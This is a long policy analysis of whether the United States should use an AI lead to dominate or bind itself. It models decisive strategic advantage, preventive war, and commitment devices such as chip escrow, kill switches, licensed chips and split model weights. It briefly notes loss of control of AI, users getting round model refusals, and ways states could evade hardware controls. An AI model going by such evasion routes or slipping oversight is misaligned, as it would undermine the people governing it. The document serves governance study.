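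People who expect catching up to get harder tend to want the United States to win first and set terms later. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race". In June 2026 the president's former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and he has argued that "every month counts". The best case for this view is that the United States may be able to widen its lead. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that without distillation the lead might be far larger than seven months. If so, a government that stopped the copying could bargain from a much stronger position in two years.

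The argument assumes that the contest has an end. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI. Officials also expected the atomic monopoly to last twenty years, and they failed to use the four years they had. Sacks's own record is awkward for his side too. 80,000 Hours points out that he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while warning that every month counted.

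The American Conservative argues instead for making American AI so useful that the world cannot do without it, while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Each new user brings data, feedback and complementary software, which improve the product and make it harder to leave. This is the lock-in that Ikenberry describes, but without the limits on the leader. The strategy would probably work well on businesses, which switch when prices change, but governments also think about what happens in a crisis, and they will remember the June suspension. It would be stronger with a promise about suspensions, which its supporters have not proposed.

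Anthropic wants democracies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by closing loopholes in the export controls, and to talk to China about safety from that position. It argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. This is a serious argument, though Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. Its paper does not explain what the United States would give up in return for agreement, and the Baruch Plan had a similar weakness. Achieving the lead might even reduce the American motive for a bargain.

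The CSIS paper calls for "restraint", by which it means fewer military commitments abroad and wariness of alliances that could drag the United States into wars, rather than Ikenberry's strategic restraint. It argues that because nuclear weapons protect the country, a gap with China matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security at home. On this view, the United States could drop its more punitive trade measures, invest in its own energy and computing power, and secure chips and minerals through looser partnerships among states, companies and investment funds.

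This policy would save enforcement costs, and it accounts for how much the United States depends on foreign suppliers. It would give those suppliers contracts but little say over how American companies and officials use AI, so it would not reassure a partner that fears abandonment. It also depends on nuclear deterrence holding whatever AI makes possible, and on no country gaining a large enough lead to overcome it.

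## Does the argument survive if AI could make a lead permanent?

The CSIS policy works only while no country can build a lead large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. Ikenberry's argument has a similar weakness, because a government that expected to stay ahead for good would have no decline to prepare for. Some people in the AI industry hope for that kind of lead. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and reach an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance the United States had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites such statements as a good reason for Russia and China to worry.

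### Strength and duration

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources that would make "complete world domination" possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also require that the state be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage.

A lead can be strong without being durable, or the reverse. The United States might keep its present lead over China for decades and still be unable to make China give up anything vital. In the algebraic model of the leader's choice, a stronger lead raises H, the leader's yearly gain from dominating, and a more durable lead lowers d, the yearly chance of losing it. Ikenberry's investment motive depends on d.

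People who think AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage usually expect it to come from faster AI research, faster economic growth or a way to defeat nuclear retaliation.

### Could AI research compound?

A technological lead normally shrinks because rivals copy it. A lead in AI could instead grow if AI systems did most of the research that produces better AI systems, because the country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a race of this kind would end with one state dominant, with humans losing control of AI, or with a major war.

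Copying is the main obstacle to a permanent lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation already closes about half of the lead that American computing power should provide. But a commenter in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If China's technology advanced at 100 times the normal rate, ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster. A copy one month old would then be about eight years out of date by ordinary standards.

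This answer works for ideas but is weaker for trained models. A thief who stole the model file would get everything the leader had learned up to that day and could use the model for research too. The thief would still need computing power to run it, and American companies have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones. So the leader could probably stay ahead despite an occasional theft, but not if rivals had both regular access to its models and a similar number of chips.

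Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if capabilities jumped suddenly. If capabilities rose gradually, other states could keep pace or interfere before the leader finished.

### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same shares of their combined output. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's initial size, t is time and k sets the pace.

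Suppose one economy starts at 60, the other at 40, and k is 0.0005. The larger grows by 3 percent a year at first and the smaller by 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output soon after year 33, so at best it describes a period before physical limits slow growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

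Trade makes a permanent lead harder to reach. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

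No country can make everything it needs. If the American government suddenly stopped trade, the country would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines. Forethought replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its former level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. When economies double every year or faster, a short period of lost output might also seem worth accepting to gain dominance.

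Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. It would also have to shut out fellow democracies, which many Americans would dislike. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

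Forethought considers such an effort most likely if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies could then be left behind in turn, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, but an ally would be wise to ask for guarantees before it helped, while the United States still needed the ally's share of world output.

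Sytsma (2026) studied the same question in *Decisive Economic Advantage* by simulating twenty years of competition between a leading and a following bloc. He drew most of the model's parameters at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the settings, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower.

Sytsma says this is not a forecast, and his choice of ranges explains much of the result. One parameter determines whether a lead in AI technology compounds, which it does when the value is positive. He drew the value evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the range was positive. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive value. Anyone who doubts that AI research will compound should therefore expect such gaps much less often. In the remaining runs where the blocs diverged, the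 leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average. Sytsma also left alliances out of his model, and he does not claim that such an advantage would be permanent.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that it "will give a decisive military advantage". To have that advantage over Russia or China, the leading state would need to stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Both now have a second-strike capability, meaning they can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker.

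Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that a state could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disrupt the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. They think AI could help with each approach, but probably not enough to make it work.

Destroying every nuclear weapon would mean finding every submarine. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but radar hardly works through seawater and there are tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to find, because AI is already good at sorting satellite images. But a government can hide the launchers under netting, build decoys or move the launchers faster, all without advanced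 AI.

An attacker would probably have to use cyberattacks to disable a rival's command networks, since some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. It could not test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

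Opinions differ on how much these difficulties would limit a much better AI. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could let a nuclear power disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers by making deception easier, an effect he calls a "fog of war machine" (quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*).

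Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. If AI went from below human level to far above it within months, rivals might have no time to adapt. They might not even notice if the leader only became better at analysing data it already collected. The leader would then have a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by attacking before rivals adapted. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on the assessment of a system that nobody had been able to test.

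As long as deterrence holds, even a permanent lead gives the leader only limited control over nuclear-armed states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on what matters most to it. Most American allies have no nuclear weapons of their own. Of the eight countries that MacAskill wants as founders alongside the United States, only Britain has them. If AI made the American lead permanent but left deterrence intact, the United States could dominate its allies more easily than its nuclear-armed rivals.

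### The rule when the lead never ends

In the earlier model, the leader should bind itself if H − B < δdq(B − L)/(1 − δ). When d is zero, the right side is also zero, so the leader should bind itself only if savings on enforcement make B, the yearly value of binding, larger than H. AI might reduce those savings too. A government whose AI systems could detect evasion and shut down a neighbour's power grid would need fewer soldiers and bribes, so domination would be worth more.

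However, nobody knows whether a lead will be permanent, so a government has to decide under uncertainty. With the earlier numbers (H = 10, B = 8, L = 3, q = 0.6 and δ = 0.95), a permanent leader gets 200 from dominating and 160 from binding. A leader with a 5 percent chance of decline each year gets 131.8 from dominating and 140.5 from binding. Binding therefore gives the leader 40 less than dominating if the lead is permanent and 8.7 more if it is not. If p is the chance that the lead is permanent, the two choices are equally good when 40p = 8.7(1 − p), or when p is about 18 percent.

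Averaging the yearly chances of decline instead would undervalue a permanent lead, because a permanent leader collects the gains from dominating for longer. Binding is worthwhile when d is above about 3.5 percent, so an official who averaged 0 and 5 percent would keep binding until p reached 30 percent.

| Assumption | Cost of binding if the lead is permanent | Cost of dominating if it is not | Chance of permanence above which the leader should dominate |
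|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier numbers, 5% yearly chance of decline | 40 | 8.7 | 18% |
| 10% yearly chance of decline | 40 | 25.5 | 39% |
| 5% chance of decline, and resistance lowers H to 9 | 20 | 19.0 | 49% |
| 10% chance of decline, and H is 9 | 20 | 32.4 | 62% |

The investment motive can therefore fail long before a permanent lead becomes likely. A government that sees a one in four chance of permanence thinks it will probably decline, but on the first row's assumptions it would still do better to dominate. Resistance from other states considerably raises the probability of permanence at which domination becomes the better choice, which is one reason for weaker states to make domination difficult.

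Weaker states lose their reason to hold out for a better bargain if they think the lead may be permanent, since the leader may never have to offer one. They also have more influence early on. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower took strong countermeasures once the leader was five times richer. The countermeasures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs where AI progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12 percent of runs where it did. The prospect of a permanent lead therefore makes weaker states more willing to settle and the leader less willing.

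### Preventive war

A rival that expects to lose its independence permanently may attack first. Katzke and Futerman use this point against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, then Russia and China have reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, perhaps through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and chip factories. Moscow and Beijing might judge that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman think this danger could be avoided if the rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, if the project stayed secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves.

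Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may attack because it wrongly believes the United States is close to a decisive advantage. The United States could then face the risk of war over a lead it was never going to get.

To add war to the model, let w be the chance that a dominating leader provokes a war in which it loses everything, and w′ the same chance if it binds itself. If its lead would otherwise be permanent, dominating is worth (1 − w)H/(1 − δ) and binding is worth (1 − w′)B/(1 − δ). The leader should bind itself when:

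**(1 − w)/(1 − w′) < B/H**

With B = 8 and H = 10, the right side is 0.8. If binding removed the danger completely, it would be worthwhile once w was above 20 percent. That threshold would rise to 28 percent if binding left a 10 percent chance of war, and to a third if binding only halved the risk. These are high chances of losing everything, and most acts of sabotage would do much less damage.

The chance of war needed to justify binding is lower for a leader that also doubts its lead will last. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be permanent or to face a 5 percent chance of decline each year. Dominating is then worth 165.9 on average and binding 150.3. If binding removed the danger of war, a chance of war just over 9 percent would justify it. The risk of preventive war could therefore tip the decision toward binding even when neither that risk nor the risk of decline would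 be enough by itself.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess it as a strategy for the United States and China.

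By contrast, Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, list the conditions that would make leaders more or less willing to attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up their work by saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about AI can make the pressure to act especially strong, but can also discourage leaders from taking large risks when they cannot tell how great or how close the danger is.

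The low estimates are easier to believe for now. An attacker would have to be confident that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was close to one and that an attack would stop it. The American government considered preventive war on the Soviet Union in the 1940s, before the Soviets had atomic bombs, and still decided against it. A Chinese or Russian government would be attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But if AI progress became dramatic and American officials talked openly of permanent superiority, a potential attacker would have less doubt that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was close to one.

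Even if the danger is serious, the leader has other ways to reduce it. RAND researchers propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy that would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Suppose w is 30 percent, so dominating is worth an average of 7 a year, against 8 for binding. If protecting data centres cost 0.5 a year and cut w to 10 percent, dominating would be worth 8.55, and the leader would again prefer to dominate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

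The risk of preventive war is a reason to reassure the states that might attack, which today means mainly China and Russia. A joint project with allies would not reassure them, and if its purpose was to outgrow authoritarian countries, it could make an attack more likely. The reassurance would have to come before the leading state had a decisive advantage, because after that its rivals could no longer stop it and it would have less to fear from them.

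### Accidents from haste

A government that builds an AI system too quickly could also lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a technology strong enough to defeat another great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that lost control of it. They think control is hardest during a sudden jump in capabilities, which is also what could produce a decisive advantage. Competition adds pressure to go ahead before safeguards are ready.

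They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that everyone hold back, and races only because it expects the others to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. An accident differs from a war because the weaker states lose from it as well, and so want to prevent it.

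Fear of accidents is always a reason for caution, but it is a reason for binding mainly while the race is close. A state with a seven-month lead gives up much of it by pausing alone for six months, so it needs its rival to pause too. A state that was certain to stay ahead could slow down without its rival's agreement. Fear of accidents therefore supports an agreement between the United States and China on the most dangerous kinds of research. American companies also race one another, but the American government can slow that race through domestic law.

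### Power at home

A state that could dominate the world with AI would have the means to dominate its own citizens. A would-be dictator usually needs soldiers, officials and workers, and can fail if they refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did these people's jobs and obeyed a small group would remove that check. Katzke and Futerman think winning a race to superintelligence would probably undermine American democracy for this reason, especially because a race requires speed and secrecy.

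A coup in the leading state would make a permanent lead more likely. Forethought's main doubt about one country outgrowing the world is that its companies would sell their technology abroad, but a group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI could stop those sales. Citizens of the leading state might not share in the gains, so H could be close to zero for them.

This gives the least reason to accept limits to a president who expects to control the AI systems, and the most to members of Congress, judges and the opposition party. They are like the parties to the domestic bargain behind Ikenberry's constitutional order, since no American politician knows who will be president when AI becomes this powerful. Senators vote on treaties, and senators of both parties have reason to limit a president they may not have chosen.

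International binding is only one way to do this. Foreign governments with inspectors and votes inside an AI project would be hard for a president to dismiss, and they might expose a secret plan. Congress could do much the same by giving several institutions control over the most powerful systems. A single international project could make matters worse, since anyone who captured it would control all of the world's frontier AI. In a note on world government, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and treats this as a further reason for a coalition of democracies like the one MacAskill proposes.

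Whatever form the limits take, legislators and judges would have to put them in place before AI systems could do the work of the officials who enforce the law.

### Not knowing who will win

The United States leads today, but China could still reach a decisive advantage first. Suppose both agree beforehand that the winner will accept limits, so that the winner gets 8 a year instead of 10 and the loser gets 6 instead of 3. A government with a chance s of winning should sign if 2s < 3(1 − s), or when s is below 60 percent, so an American government that put its chance at 90 percent should refuse.

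The answer changes if losing would be a disaster. If the United States valued life under a permanently dominant China at −20 instead of 3, it should sign the mutual promise unless its chance of winning was above about 93 percent. Many people who urge the United States to race describe a Chinese victory as that kind of disaster. They have a consistent reason to refuse to sign only if they are almost certain that the United States would win or think that China would break the promise.

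Insurance stops being a reason for an agreement on restraint once one side has clearly won, because the winner no longer needs it. This reason also appeals most to the side that is behind, so China has more reason than the United States to propose such an agreement.

### Moral reasons

An American government might also hold back because it thinks dominating other people is wrong. A permanent lead makes this reason stronger, since people dominated by a state that will never decline cannot expect its fall to free them. In the model, a government that valued treating other countries fairly at more than 2 a year would bind itself even with no chance of decline.

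Acting on such a view could also become easier. If AI made the United States 100 times as rich, it could give away a tenth of its income and still be 90 times as rich as before. But this is an argument only for sharing the benefits of AI. Greater wealth does not make it easier for a government to let others vote on what its AI systems may do, and some officials would think it immoral to share that power with an authoritarian government.

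Moral convictions also change with elections, so a president who respected other countries' independence might hand a permanent lead to a successor who did not. A government that worries about this has a reason to limit its successors now, while foreign chip suppliers, other nuclear powers and Congress can still restrain an American president.

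## Can a leader make a promise that its future power could not break?

If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, the people and governments that can restrain its president today might lose that ability, so a limit that works now could fail when other countries needed it most. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could still credibly commit not to "trample" its rivals, meaning not to use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Under this narrow promise, the United States could still build the most powerful AI, keep the profits and make its decisions alone. Patell and Guest think even this much restraint would benefit the United States, because it would give rivals less reason to attack first.

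### Why rivals would doubt the promise

One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little to a far stronger United States. Suppose the country deposited $1 trillion abroad, about twelve days of its output, as a guarantee. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, the deposit would equal about three hours of output.

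The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is what its government privately wants, which an election or the experience of holding power can change. No government has ever had the kind of power in question, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt models in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. In their version, state A tries to show that it will hold back. Its government is either restrained, and would gain nothing from trampling state B, or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

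1. A sends a signal that costs it m.
2. B attacks or waits. An attack costs each side c.
3. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

If A holds back, both sides get 0. If an aggressive A exploits its advantage, it gains V_D and B loses V_B, which is more than c.

Suppose c is 20, V_D is 60 and V_B is 100. With no signal, B should wait only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive at 20 percent or less. B loses 20 by attacking, which equals its expected loss from a 20 percent chance of losing 100. B would be harder to reassure if it could lose less by acting, through the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect. If it lost 5, it would wait only if the chance were 5 percent or less.

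Suppose A spends 15 on foreign aid to show its good intentions. A restrained government will do this to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive government will do it too, because it can then exploit its advantage and still come out 45 ahead. To make B wait, the restrained government would spend up to 20 and the aggressive one up to 80. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so B learns nothing from the aid. The same is true of later costs that A will have to pay whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Sharing benefits without conditions therefore does not show that the giver will hold back once it is dominant.

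A can instead accept a penalty that applies only if it exploits its advantage, which political scientists call "tying hands". A restrained government loses nothing by accepting the penalty, while an aggressive one has to weigh it against the gain from domination.

| What A has agreed to | Aggressive A's payoff if it exploits | Its payoff if it holds back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 | Exploits |
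| Spend 15 whatever happens | 45 | −15 | Exploits |
| Lose 40 if it exploits | 20 | 0 | Exploits |
| Lose 70 if it exploits | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Lose 70 if it exploits, after V_D has risen to 600 | 530 | 0 | Exploits |

The penalty reassures B only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination:

**m ≥ V_D**

If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of government sign. B still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The last row of the table shows the power shift problem, in which the penalty stays the same while the prize grows tenfold.

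Signing could reveal A's type in one special case. An aggressive A might fear that, if it left its advantage unused, B would catch up and threaten it. If A feared this more than an early war, it would refuse to sign an agreement with a large enough penalty. The refusal would reveal that A was aggressive, and B would attack.

Patell and Guest also work out when B should wait if a restrained government might turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. B should wait only if the chance of this is no more than c/V_B, which is 20 percent here. Suppose each election had a one in ten chance of bringing in an aggressive government that then stayed in power. The chance of having an aggressive government would be 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three, so B would wait if the advantage were two elections away, but not three.

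This calculation assumes that an aggressive government would exploit its advantage, which is true only if the penalty is smaller than V_D. A penalty of 70 would deter a hostile successor as well as a hostile incumbent, unless the successor valued domination at more than 70. A large enough penalty would therefore deter both, but it is difficult to find anyone who could impose it on a dominant state.

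Voters and foreign governments usually punish broken promises. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gained from it. Foreign governments punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some reputational penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself. They therefore look for penalties that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

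### Assets held abroad

Patell and Guest consider an escrow, much like Norra's deposit in the river example, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. In the game, a refundable deposit must meet the same condition as any other penalty, m ≥ V_D, but A has already handed over the assets.

If the United States put up money as a guarantee and got it back on a fixed date, it could break its promise the next day. Computer chips kept in another country avoid this problem, because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and use them over the internet. The host government could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

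The loss might be too small to stop a leader from breaking its promise. The Institute for Progress estimates that losing half of its chips would shorten the United States' technical lead by only about three months. The country could also run only half as many AI systems at once, which might matter more in a war. A state with an overwhelming advantage could perhaps accept both losses. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical objects.

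A dominant state could also take the chips back by force. It would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack elsewhere. The rival would need to know that the United States had not built duplicate data centres at home. The United States would want assurance that the host would not invent a breach to keep the chips.

### Shared kill switches

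MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project would put half of its data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. According to Forethought, the purpose is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

The switches would be least reliable in the American half. American soldiers could surround those buildings while engineers disconnected the switches, and the other founders might find out only when they tried to use them. The switches would also have to cover every important data centre, so inspectors would need to check that the United States had no large hidden ones.

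Washington might refuse to let New Zealand shut down its data centres. Forethought mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each founder's share matched its investment, the eight founders other than the United States would together own about 22 percent of the chips. Destroying all of those chips would leave the United States with the other 78 percent.

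A licence that expires is harder to escape than a kill switch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in security processor that could stop them from working without a valid licence. Each bloc of states could then hold a veto over much of the others' computing power. An American government could disable a kill switch by cutting its cable, but if it cut off the source of its licences, its own chips would stop when the last licence ran out.

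Aarne and Petrie also propose chips that enforce agreed rules on AI training. Changing the rules would need the digital signatures of all the major states or blocs in the agreement, so no state could rewrite them alone. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend it, so one state could not stall the system by refusing to sign.

A state could still tamper with its chips, divert some to a secret site, or make new ones without the security processor. Making new chips would give other states time to react, and no country can currently make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Inspectors would have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and test samples. But if one state secretly found a way round the security processor, it could ignore the rules while everyone else still obeyed them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think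 an agreement that only verifies compliance might be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could drop its own limits at once. Patell and Guest note that the chips might take several years to develop.

### Divided model weights

MacAskill's plan would also encrypt the project's model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but one point leaves its direction open. Shamir's method applies the same principle to a more complex curve, so any six founders could recover the decryption key, while any five would learn nothing about it.

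This would stop the United States from leaving with a locked model. It would not help once the founders had unlocked the model to run it, because whoever controlled the building could copy the weights. Inspectors might miss the copying, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to detect.

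The founders could instead make sure that nobody ever held the whole model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) give each participant one block of a model's layers. At short intervals, neighbouring participants multiply the weights on one side of their boundary by a random matrix and the weights on the other side by its inverse. The changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but a block copied today will not fit a neighbouring block copied next week. The paper tests the method on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Making the change every 30 seconds slowed the models by 3 percent. An attacker who joined mismatched blocks needed at least 60 percent as much training data to repair the model as to train it from scratch.

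The method assumes that any attacker controls only a small share of the computers. A state with half of them could probably hold every block at once. Even if it could not, it might pay for a new training run, since its own engineers would have helped build the first model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an international body issues the keys needed to deploy it. This would control deployment, but it would not prevent misuse inside the laboratory after training. Internal use might be the most valuable use for a dominant state, which could use the model to develop weapons or better AI without releasing it.

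In all these schemes, outsiders would have to check that the weights stayed where they should and that insiders could not remove them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. By Aarne and Petrie's figures, inspectors who tested one chip in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of a thousand compromised chips. But extracting a model might take only one compromised chip, which they would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding.

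### Weapons that can only defend

A leader could also limit the weapons that AI helps to design. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. If most of the American arsenal worked this way, the United States could defend itself but could not strike first.

Rivals would have to verify that the shields were genuine, that the United States could not remove the limits, and that it was not building ordinary weapons to use instead. A government that wanted to attack could also feed its own shields false evidence that somebody had attacked it, and an enemy could hide a real attack so that the shields stayed locked. Each government would have an incentive to propose rules that it secretly knew how to fool.

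Limits on location are simpler, because the weapon only has to determine where it is. A missile could disable itself on entering another country's airspace, but then the state could not use it to retaliate either. The locks that governments put on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they stop unauthorised people from firing the weapons, whereas a lock of this kind would have to stop the government itself.

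Developers could try to apply the same idea to AI by training systems to refuse to help trample another country or to build successors without the same limit. Patell and Guest regard this as an unsolved problem. Users often get round refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a system lacked a dangerous ability. They can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), checking an AI system's capabilities takes an inspector as capable as the system. If developers did make the limits permanent, they might be unable to correct their own mistakes.

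### Automatic penalties

A penalty on a dominant state is weak if somebody must decide to impose it. Patell and Guest therefore consider penalties that take effect automatically. For instance, evidence of an American first strike could trigger a power cut at important military data centres.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party reported a serious violation to the Security Council, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could not veto their return. Baruch had wanted the same limit on the veto in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

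A physical trigger would not need their cooperation, but either side might try to interfere with it. The United States could install a second power supply, move the work elsewhere or tamper with the sensors. A rival could fake evidence of an American strike to switch off American defences. An override would protect against false triggers, but a dominant state could use it to escape the penalty. The larger the penalty, the more both sides would have to trust the sensors.

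Patell and Guest describe escrow, active shields and automatic penalties as speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they say it is far from obvious that the country should.

### Reassuring an uncertain rival

The requirements are demanding because they assume the hardest case, in which B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to trample others.

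These doubts multiply together, which lowers B's estimate of the overall chance that it will be trampled. With the earlier numbers, B attacks if that estimate is above 20 percent. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then trample B. The overall chance is 29 percent, so B attacks. If American measures lowered the last figure to 40 percent, the overall chance would be just under 20 percent and B would wait. If B were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the measures would have to lower that figure to 20 percent.

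So modest measures could be enough, even though none is certain to restrain a dominant state. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. The details of such measures would matter. For example, a 2014 bill would have required consultation with Congress over combat operations that involved the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a strike by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

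A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the restraint only has to last until then. This makes a deposit with a fixed end date more useful, because it could cover the years when the rival is most exposed.

But dramatic progress in AI could quickly remove a rival's doubts, and measures that had been enough would no longer be enough. The United States would then need stronger measures at short notice, but technical ones could take years to build. The measures themselves could also alarm a rival. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were coming soon.

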